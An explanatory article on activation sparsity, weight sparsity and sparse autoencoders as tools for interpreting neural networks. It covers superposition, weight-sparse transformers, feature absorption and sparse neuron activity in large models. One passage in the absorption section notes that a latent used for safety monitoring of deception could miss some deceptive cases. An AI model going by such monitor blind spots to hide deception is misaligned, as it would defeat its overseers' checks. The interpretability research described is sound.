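# Activation sparsity and weight sparsity as two routes to interpretable neural networks

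## The difference between few active units and few connections

A neural network consists of simple units, each of which turns the numbers it receives into one number and passes it to other units. Activation sparsity means that most units output zero on any one input. Weight sparsity means that most of the weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, are zero, so most pairs of units have no connection. Brains have both kinds of sparsity. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad, 2021) cites neuroscience studies in which fewer than 2% of neurons in the neocortex fire for a given input and the density of local connections is often below 5%. Standard artificial networks have little of either, since nearly all their weights are nonzero and, according to the same paper, between half and all of the units in a layer are usually active.

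Engineers want sparsity for speed, since a computer can in principle skip every multiplication by zero. Researchers in interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, want it because a person can read a short list but not one with four million entries. Activation sparsity shortens the list of units active on a given input, while weight sparsity shortens the list of connections between units.

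### Counting the weights in one small layer

Consider a network with two weight matrices:

h = f(Wx), y = Vh

The input x is a list of 256 numbers, one per channel. The matrix W has 8,192 rows, one for each neuron, or unit in the middle of the layer. Row i holds the 256 weights with which neuron i reads the channels. The activation function f turns the resulting 8,192 sums into the activations h. A common choice for f is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero; another is TopK, which keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Column i of V holds the 256 weights with which neuron i writes to the output channels y. Each neuron therefore has 512 weights, and the layer has 8,192 × 512 = 4,194,304 weights. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many blocks of roughly this form. Their channels make up the residual stream, a running list of numbers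 that every block reads from and adds to.

The L0 of a list or matrix is the number of its nonzero entries. The layer has activation sparsity if the L0 of h on one input is small compared with 8,192. It has weight sparsity if the L0 of W and V together is small compared with 4,194,304.

Suppose that every weight is nonzero and that 8 neurons are active on some input. Those neurons have 8 × 512 = 4,096 weights, and the other neurons contribute nothing to y. Suppose instead that 1 weight in 100 is nonzero and every neuron is active. The input then uses all the nonzero weights, about 41,943, which is ten times as many as before. But each neuron has only about 5 of them, perhaps three incoming and two outgoing. With both kinds of sparsity, the input uses 8 active neurons with about 5 nonzero weights each, or about 41 weights in total.

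| | Weights that one input uses | Nonzero weights in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dense weights, all neurons active | 4,194,304 | 4,194,304 |
| Dense weights, 8 neurons active | 4,096 | 4,194,304 |
| 1 weight in 100 nonzero, all neurons active | about 41,943 | about 41,943 |
| 1 weight in 100 nonzero, 8 neurons active | about 41 | about 41,943 |

Activation sparsity shrinks the first column and leaves the second unchanged. The next input may activate 8 different neurons, with another 4,096 weights to explain, and a reader would need at least 1,024 inputs to see every neuron active once. *Sparsing Law* (2024) contrasts activation sparsity with pruning (the deletion of weights from a trained network), noting that activation sparsity selects the important neurons separately for each input and permanently removes no parameters. Hunter and colleagues point out that, in practice, a programmer can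 locate the nonzero weights once, in advance, while the computer has to find the active units again for every input. The weight-sparse layer leaves a reader more weights to explain on any single input, but its list of 41,943 weights is complete and also covers untested inputs.

*Weight Sparsity Complements Activity Sparsity in Neuromorphic Language Models* (Mukherji, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for combining the two. If λₐ is the share of active units and λ_w the share of nonzero weights, the share of the work that remains is λₐ × λ_w. Here that is 8/8,192 × 1/100, or one part in 102,400. The rule assumes that the active units have an average number of connections. If the units that fire most also have the most connections, the true share is higher.

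The figure of 4,096 also makes activation sparsity look somewhat better than it is. A silent neuron drops out of the sum for y, but explaining why it did not fire requires its 256 reading weights in W. The 4,096 weights belong only to the active neurons, so they don't explain why the other 8,184 were silent.

L0 is also a strict count, because a value of 0.0001 counts as nonzero. In *La RoSA*, a paper on speeding up language models, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the activation functions in most current models do not naturally produce zeros. Earlier methods for such models therefore treated every activation below some small threshold as zero. Liu and colleagues object that a small activation can still change the output substantially if it is multiplied by large weights.

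### Few units per input, few inputs per unit

In a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, the number of nonzero entries in a row is the L0 of h, or how many neurons fire on that input. Neuroscientists call a low count population sparseness. The number of nonzero entries in a column is how many inputs make that neuron fire, and a low count there is called lifetime sparseness, or selectivity. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* uses the same formula for both, applying it over all odours for one cell and over all cells for one odour.

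For units that are either on or off, the average fraction of units active per input equals the average fraction of inputs that activate each unit, as Foldiak and Endres (2008) note in *Sparse coding*. Both equal the number of active entries in a table of units by inputs, divided by the total number of entries. If 8 of 8,192 neurons fire on each input, the average neuron fires on 1 input in 1,024.

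Averages can mislead, though. Suppose the same 8 neurons fire on every input and the rest never fire. Every row is as sparse as before, but a neuron's firing carries no information about the input. Or suppose all 8,192 neurons fire together on 1 input in 1,024 and are otherwise silent. Each neuron is then highly selective, but an explanation of the rare input that activates them has to cover the entire layer. Foldiak and Endres use perfectly correlated units like these to show that selectivity alone does not guarantee a sparse code. When activations are graded, even the two averages can differ. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016), an analysis of an algorithm for learning features, lists population and lifetime sparsity as separate requirements. It also requires high dispersal, meaning that all features have about the same overall activation, which rules out the case where the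 same 8 neurons always fire.

### A short description of when a unit fires

The hope behind activation sparsity is that a unit that fires rarely will fire for one describable reason, such as the text being inside a quoted string. A property of the input that a model represents is called a feature. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to label the neurons of the language model GPT-2 automatically, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

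The leading explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than there are units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treated a feature as a direction in activation space, which may not line up with a single neuron. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but stored more of them, in overlapping directions, when each was rarely active.

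Superposition is useful when features are active together rarely enough. For example, a network could represent five features, A to E, as directions spaced 72 degrees apart, in order, around a circle. If only A is active, with strength 1, projecting onto each direction gives 1 for A, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The 0.31 is interference, a false trace of absent features. Subtracting 0.31 from every value and applying ReLU leaves only A, at 0.69. If A and C are both active at strength 1, they partly cancel, so each has a value of 0.19, while B, which lies between them and is absent, has a value of 0.62. After the same subtraction and ReLU, only B remains, so the network detects an absent feature and misses both active ones.

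In this account, few features are active on any given input, but many neurons may be. A feature whose direction has components along hundreds of neurons changes the activations of all of them whenever it occurs. To try to recover the features from these activations, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are wide networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few active features.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons can represent two features along diagonal directions, so that each neuron responds to both features even though there are no more features than neurons. The post on polysemanticity describes a small ReLU network that approximates the product of two numbers a and b by subtracting a rough version of (a − b)² from a rough version of (a + b)². A researcher who varies a and b one at a time will find neurons that respond to both and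 may call them polysemantic, though the problem has only two dimensions. Rotating the axes recovers the features in both cases. With superposition, such as 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

### A short list of what a unit reads and writes

Weight sparsity helps in a different way, by giving each unit fewer inputs. *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, a post about a method for reducing the number of connections between features, compares a unit to a function in a computer program. A function that takes 5 arguments is much easier to understand than one that takes tens of thousands and uses them all. In the layer above, a neuron with about 5 nonzero weights resembles the first function, and one with 512 is much closer to the second.

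Short lists of this kind make it practical to look for circuits. OpenAI's article *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* uses "circuit" to mean the part of a model responsible for one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. The paper it summarises, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), defines nodes and edges so that a circuit's size can be counted. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text), or a single place where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible circuit through the layer above is one neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel, which makes 3 nodes and 2 edges.

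Ablation is the usual test of whether a proposed circuit is the real one. The researcher replaces a unit's activation with a fixed value, runs the rest of the model normally and measures how much worse the output gets. The result depends on the value chosen. If a neuron's activation is 5 on every input, setting it to zero shifts y by 5 times the neuron's column of V, which makes the neuron look important even though it carries no information about the input, while setting it to its average changes nothing. Gao and colleagues use averages. They ablate everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit is enough for the task, then ablate only the circuit to test whether the model can do the task without it.

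Passing both tests is good evidence, but not proof, of faithfulness, which means that an explanation matches what the model computes. An average removes variation that the model may depend on. Gao and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which the researcher replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with any value it takes elsewhere in the training data. In their early results, this test was much harder for circuits to pass.

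Researchers have disagreed about how much sparse weights help interpretability. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, says that sparse weights make the relationships between neurons much simpler to analyse, but it also cites work that found individual neurons in pruned networks no easier to interpret. *SPARLING* (2023) went further, claiming that sparse parameters make only one- and two-layer models interpretable and that their use in larger models is for efficiency. That was too pessimistic. Most of the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained had eight layers, and the team traced several circuits through models of this kind by hand. The survey's narrower point about individual neurons is harder to dismiss, because a neuron with only three inputs can still be hard to interpret if each input is itself a mixture of features.

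### Why neither sparsity implies the other

Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. If every entry of W and V is nonzero and f is TopK with K = 8, the weights are dense but the activations are sparse. If each neuron instead receives input from a single channel through a positive weight, W has only one nonzero entry per row. The activations are still dense if f is ReLU and the channels always carry positive numbers, because all 8,192 neurons then fire on every input.

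Training can still produce a correlation between the two kinds of sparsity. Gao and colleagues found that as they made their models' weights sparser, the activations in the residual stream became more sharply peaked around zero. But this result is about what those models learned, so researchers can't use it to infer one kind of sparsity from the other in another network. If they care about both, they have to count both active units and connections.

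### Both counts depend on the choice of units

Activation sparsity and weight sparsity both depend on the basis, which is the choice of axes used to describe a point as a list of numbers. The same point has different coordinates in a different basis.

A two-channel example shows this for weights. A neuron that reads only the first of two channels, a and b, has reading weights (1, 0), with an L0 of 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the channels carry 0.71(a − b) and 0.71(a + b). The neuron then needs weights (0.71, 0.71), with an L0 of 2, to receive a and fire on exactly the same inputs as before.

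*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the general case. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which means a rotation or reflection, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Replace x with Qx, W with WQᵀ and V with QV. Then

(WQᵀ)(Qx) = Wx

so h is unchanged, and the output is Qy, the old output in the new coordinates. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves that one can carry such a rotation through an entire transformer without altering the result, provided that the blocks are joined by RMSNorm, an operation that rescales a list of numbers by its overall size. A rotation does not change that size. LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the average of the channels, and this breaks the symmetry, but *SliceGPT* also shows how to convert LayerNorm networks to RMSNorm.

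In the weight-sparse layer, a typical rotation of the 256 channels turns a row of W with three nonzero entries into one with 256. The L0 of the weights rises from 1% of the maximum to 100%, but the network still computes the same function, and every neuron's activation, and hence the L0 of h, stays the same on every input. Pruning methods can exploit this freedom. *DenoiseRotator* (2025) rotates the weights before pruning, which changes the importance scores that decide which weights to delete.

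The activations in the channels also depend on the axes. Liu and colleagues rotate the input to each layer so that its axes follow the directions in which sample data vary most, then apply TopK. Setting 40% of activations to zero this way in LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by only 0.17. *RoShift* (2026) bases the rotation on the weights as well as the data, because a direction with little variation can still matter if it is multiplied by large weights. Both methods are meant to make models faster, and nothing about them makes the rotated axes meaningful to a person.

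Rotating h before ReLU would give a different function, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when the architecture singles it out in this way, and they argue that it makes sense to ask whether an individual unit is interpretable only in such a basis. Neurons in a privileged basis may still be hard to interpret, since features may be spread across several neurons, as they are in superposition. The residual channels of an ordinary transformer are not similarly privileged, but a training rule that holds most weights at zero makes them so, because a rotation would break the rule.

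Foldiak and Endres raise the possibility of defining a code's sparseness as the highest value it can reach under any invertible linear change of axes. This measure would not depend on the basis, but the reader would still have to find the axes, which is most of the problem for interpretability.

### Sparse connections between features

The interesting units may not be the neurons, so Leo Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse transformer paper, distinguishes three kinds of sparsity. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most of the weights are zero. Circuit sparsity is also called connection sparsity, a name less likely to be mistaken for a claim about the size of one circuit. Gao's definition of activation sparsity concerns how often one feature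 is active across inputs, which corresponds to a column in the table of inputs and neurons, whereas the L0 of h counts the neurons active on one input, which is a row.

If we treat the neurons and residual channels themselves as the features, weight sparsity implies connection sparsity, because a missing weight is a missing connection. Without that assumption, neither implies the other. A feature spread over 50 neurons with about 5 weights each can have up to 250 connections, even though the weight matrices are sparse. Conversely, rotating the channels of a weight-sparse network fills every row of W with nonzero weights, but the features keep their few connections, now along directions that no longer match the channels.

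One can therefore pursue sparse connections without sparse weights, by first choosing a set of features and then training for few links between them. Jacobian sparse autoencoders do this by learning features for which most entries of the Jacobian are close to zero. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Gao argues for making the weights sparse instead, because this is a very direct way to be certain that the connections are sparse. A weight of exactly zero leaves no faint link for an explanation to ignore. In a post under the name leogao (2025) that announced the paper and shares its title, Gao described the resulting circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent", which corresponds to the second column of the weight count above. The drawback, which Gao calls terrible, is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation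 to train as dense models of similar ability, by the paper's estimate.

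## Sparse autoencoders and the features they find in dense models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a dense model's activations using features, only a few of which are active on each input, without changing the model. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers used sparse codes to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images.

### Sparse codes for natural images

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), described a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns:

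I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The patterns φᵢ are the same for every image, while the coefficient aᵢ gives the strength of pattern i in one particular patch. The algorithm chose both to minimise

E = Σ (I − Î)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

where Î is the rebuilt patch, σ is a scaling constant and S is a function such as |x| or log(1 + x²). The first term measures the error in rebuilding the patch, and the second puts a cost on activity. With S = log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, a single coefficient of 1 costs 0.69. Two coefficients of 0.71 have the same total squared strength but cost 0.81, so the cheaper description puts the activity into one pattern.

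The training data were 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. After training on about 400,000 patches, most of the 192 patterns resembled short edges or stripes with a particular position, orientation and scale. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to very similar patterns.

Edges emerge because they can describe natural images with few coefficients. An edge changes dozens of pixels together, and a pattern with the same shape accounts for all of them with one coefficient. A code made of single pixels would need dozens of coefficients, and one made of waves that span the whole patch would need many waves that cancel out everywhere except at the edge.

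Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, produces patterns of the second kind. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, and Olshausen and Field point out that these cannot capture lines and edges. PCA gives patterns that look identical for natural images and for noise with the same mix of frequencies but no edges.

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studies codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions. Superposition presents the same problem in a neural network, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

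### The encoder, the decoder and the cap

The image algorithm had to search for the best coefficients separately for each patch. An SAE replaces the search with an encoder, which computes them in one step. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard equations. If x is a list of d activations from one place in the model, then

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

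x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here z holds the activations of the SAE's n hidden units, and n is usually many times larger than d. Researchers call these units latents, to distinguish them from the features they may represent. Row i of the encoder W_enc determines when latent i fires, and column i of the decoder W_dec is the direction the latent adds to the rebuilt activations x̂. The two b terms are learned offsets.

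The L1 penalty ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents' activations. It is used in place of L0, the number of nonzero activations, which gradient-based training cannot reduce directly because a count changes in jumps. The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations. If a feature has strength 1 and its latent has a decoder column of length 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

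A TopK SAE avoids this shrinkage by fixing the number of active latents:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

A cap on active latents pushes each one to specialise. Suppose two features, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), never occur together, and an SAE has two latents with decoder columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Two thirds of the first column plus one third of the second gives A, and the reverse gives B. The SAE can rebuild both features exactly, but both latents fire each time, so a reader can't identify the feature from which latents are active. If only one latent can be active (K = 1), the best reconstruction of A with either column leaves a squared error of 0.2, while columns that point along A and B leave no error.

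Under this rule, a latent outside the top K contributes nothing to x̂, so the reconstruction error on that input does not change its weights. A latent that never fires therefore stops learning. In the 2024 SAE paper, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die this way. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE, partly by adding a second loss that trains dead latents to account for the remaining error.

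A description can use few active latents without being meaningful. The same paper notes that an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by assigning a latent to every possible direction. This SAE would have the lowest possible L0 but would reveal no structure.

Neither loss pushes any weight to zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the 2,304 residual channels of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Each SAE's encoder and decoder together have about 340 million weights, and the model's own weights stay as dense as before. Even if only 160 latents are active, the encoder needs all of its 170 million weights to determine which. Each latent reads from and writes to every channel, so the direct path from one latent to a later one, called a virtual weight,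 is almost never exactly zero, even if it carries only interference.

### When only one sparse code fits

An SAE's latents would be an arbitrary choice if many different sparse codes could reconstruct the same activations equally well. Roughly, there is only one solution if each input contains few features, no two small sets of features produce the same activations, and the features appear in enough different combinations in the data.

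Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved conditions under which sparse data determine the features that generated them. They assume that each data point is y = Aa, where the columns of A are the m feature directions and a has at most k nonzero entries. They require that different vectors a with at most k nonzero entries always give different y. Random directions usually satisfy this condition even when there are many more features than dimensions, provided k is small enough. If the data also include k + 1 random examples of every possible set of k features, then any code that reconstructs the data exactly with at most k active features per input matches the original code, apart from the order and scale of the features.

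The last requirement is very demanding. Ten features that occur two at a time form 45 pairs, so 135 examples are enough. For 16,384 features with 32 active at a time, the same formula gives about 10¹⁰¹ examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover any real SAE, partly because real SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the extreme case where features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one.

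Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extended the theory to SAEs too small to hold every feature. Under their assumptions, such an SAE recovers the most common features first if the number of active latents is about right. They give the example of a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space, but describing a tree on its own then takes a second word, "nosidewalk", so the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

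### What current SAEs deliver

SAEs have spread quickly from small models to large ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. A year later, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Google's Gemma Scope 2, described in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs and transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks that predict a layer's output from its input. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses the latents that a benchmark activates as a fingerprint of what it tests. Two benchmarks that activate largely the same latents are probably similar, and researchers can check this without running many models on both.

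SAE reconstructions still lose a lot of the information in the original activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. An older measure gave the same SAE a score of 98.2%. That measure compares how much the SAE worsens the model's predictions with how much setting all the activations to zero worsens them. Setting them to zero does so much damage that even a poor SAE scores well.

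Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence that SAEs find stable features. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. They compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match of at least 0.7 in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

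Ordinary language models come with no list of true features to check these directions against, although a transformer trained so that few neurons fire can provide one. Korznikov and colleagues instead generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which applies the cap to a whole batch and lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, recovered only 3. It still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while finding almost none of the features.

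When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the three other designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This fits the prediction that SAEs find common features first, and it is a serious limitation for anyone searching for a rare behaviour.

SAEs have also had mixed results in practice. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced negative results on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority. It also cites AxBench, a test of methods for steering language models, in which even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. SAEs' interpretability advantage over a model's own units may also be small, as the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*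 (2025) indicates.

### How sparsity splits and absorbs features

A latent for mathematics in a small SAE may become separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one. This is called feature splitting, and it is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens (words or pieces of words) that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". A reader can easily find both latents and combine them.

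Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not fire on the token "short". A second latent, which fired on variants of the word "short", supplied the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. Ablating the second latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from that latent.

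The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose that P, "starts with S", and C, "the word is short", are perpendicular directions of length 1. As in the toy model that Chanin and colleagues trained, P is present on 25% of inputs and C on 5%, always with P. Without absorption, the two latents' decoder columns are P and C. With absorption, they are P and P + C, and the first latent's encoder subtracts C, so only the second latent is active when C is present.

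| Input | Share of inputs | Activations without absorption | Activations with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| P and C | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average L1 | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both solutions rebuild every input perfectly, so absorption lowers the total loss by 0.05λ. Partial absorption also lowers the loss, because if the second latent takes over a share δ of P, the average L1 is 0.20 + 0.05(2 − δ), which falls as δ rises. Many SAEs keep their decoder columns at length 1. The second activation then has to be 1.41, and the average L1 is 0.27, still below 0.30. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption frees one of its K places for another feature.

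Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. This error is worrying for safety monitoring because a latent that seems to represent deception could fail to activate on some cases of deception, and this would not be apparent from the examples that activate it most strongly.

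The table depends on P and C always having the same relative strength. If P's strength varies relative to C's, a single latent cannot supply the right amount of P each time. In a toy model with varying strengths, absorption was only partial, and the first latent usually fired weakly as a correction.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about larger SAEs. In their experiments, the best single latent for "starts with a" became less accurate as the SAEs grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so they suspect that too low a limit on active latents causes much of the splitting. This doesn't refute Chanin and colleagues' finding, because Peng and colleagues measured how well a latent detects a feature in embedding models, whereas Chanin and colleagues used ablation to determine which latent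 affected a language model's answer.

### Interpretable latents from random networks

Researchers commonly judge an SAE by asking a language model to explain its latents and then testing whether the explanations predict when they fire. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on networks that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs with K = 32 on five versions of each:

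- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and output weights left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred.

A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 explained 100 latents from each SAE, then used each explanation to predict whether the latent fired on highlighted tokens. The score is the area under a curve of correct detections against false alarms, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models.

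The likely reason is that text is sparse before a network processes it, since each position contains one token out of tens of thousands. If the input is x = Dz, with few nonzero entries in z, multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few entries of z active. In the control, no token has a consistent vector, which removes this structure.

The latents from trained and random models did differ in kind. One latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "trainers", whether it referred to people, training devices or shoes. In the trained model, later layers had more latents that responded to a variety of tokens with a common meaning, while latents in random models continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues' result means that one cannot conclude from a good average score that a latent reflects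 something the model learned. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the trained model and randomising part of the SAE. They required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs had an explanation score of 0.87, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and scored 0.73 on editing facts, against 0.72. The constraint still left them considerable room to learn, because a direction that meets it can have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to its starting one.

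Completely frozen decoders are a fairer baseline, and they scored lower on editing, at 0.57–0.62 against 0.72–0.74. But when the single best latent was used to predict a concept such as sentiment, a frozen decoder matched normal training at 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue more generally against decomposing activations in isolation. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of one layer's outputs, from features of the model, which its own computations use. An SAE trained on a single layer has no information about how later layers use the activations, so it can find features of the activations but miss features of the model.

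One example is a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE can describe each object with one active latent, such as "blue square", or with two, such as "blue" and "square". The sparsity objective favours the first description, but the model uses the second. In another example, ten ReLU neurons approximate x², and the next weight matrix uses only the combination of their activations that gives the answer. The other nine independent directions are by-products, but an SAE may assign latents to them because the activations alone don't show which direction the next matrix uses.

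The uniqueness theorems resolve part of this. A single "blue square" latent works only if colour and shape always have the same relative strength, and absorption has the same requirement. If the two vary independently, one latent cannot reconstruct both, so separate latents work better. But even a unique description of the activations may include features that later layers don't use. The stability that Peng and colleagues found doesn't rule this out either, because a regularity in ordinary text could produce matching latents whether or not the model uses it.

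The best reply is that weights alone mean nothing to a person. Someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. To find out, researchers have to look at which inputs produce which activations. This is a good reason to keep studying activations, but not to study each layer in isolation. Chughtai and Bushnaq themselves suggest also using information from several layers or from the weights. Ablation supplies some of that information after the SAE is trained, as it did for the "short" latent. It can show that a latent matters to the output, but it tests only the latents the SAE has already found, so it could miss a better set of features.

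## Large models whose neurons are mostly silent by default

An SAE describes a model's activations with sparse features, but some large models have sparse activity in their own neurons, although nobody designed them that way. Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured this sparsity in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. They studied the MLP blocks of transformers, which compute h = f(Wx) and y = Vh. They used ReLU for f, so they could count the nonzero entries of h without choosing a threshold.

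### Few active neurons in T5 and vision transformers

T5-Base is a Google language model with 220 million parameters and 24 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Before training, about half of its neurons were active on each token, because random weights make the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs positive roughly as often as negative. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, or about 83 neurons per layer, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. In ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, the average was 6.3%. ViT-B/16 normally uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but switching to ReLU lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

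Li and colleagues ran 409,600 tokens through T5's first layer to check whether the same few neurons fired every time. A few neurons fired on about half the tokens, but 93.5% fired on less than a tenth. Even the least active neuron fired on roughly four tokens, or about 0.001%.

Larger models had a smaller percentage of active neurons. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, while every layer of the shallower versions had more than 1%. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage but raised the number of active neurons. The number matters more to someone trying to explain an output, since 1% of 50,000 neurons is 500 neurons to examine, compared with 150 for 5% of 3,000.

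### Sparse activity after training on noise

The sparsity does not seem to depend on structure in the data. Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on images with random labels and, in a separate experiment, on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active.

A large model can memorise a fixed set of random examples, so researchers also trained one on an endless supply of new random images with random labels, which leaves nothing to learn or memorise. Some of the middle layers were denser than with a fixed set, but only about 10–20% of their neurons were active, still far below the initial 50%. In much smaller two-layer networks, the same kind of data left almost no neurons active, while accuracy stayed at 10%, the chance level for ten classes.

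A network can therefore have very sparse activations without having learned anything about its inputs, so a low L0 of h does not show that the active neurons represent anything. Heap and colleagues' finding about SAEs trained on random transformers is a reason for similar caution. The neurons of an ordinary T5 may still represent something, but researchers need other evidence to show what.

### Why training silences neurons

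Li and colleagues could explain the very beginning of the process. Let pᵢ be the weighted sum that neuron i receives, hᵢ its activation, vᵢ its column of V, and t the target output. If the loss is half the squared error, then for an active neuron

∂loss/∂pᵢ = hᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ_{j≠i} hⱼ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩ − ⟨vᵢ, t⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Before training, the columns of V are random and unrelated to one another or to the target, so the last two terms average zero. The first term is always positive, and a training step that follows the gradient downhill therefore tends to lower pᵢ. In plainer terms, an untrained neuron writes in a random direction, which on average only adds error, and turning it down helps.

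This proof covers only the last layer and the first training step, because V depends on the targets after that. In practice, the drift continues for a while. In BERT, another language model, the neurons' summed inputs started out centred on zero and quickly shifted towards negative values.

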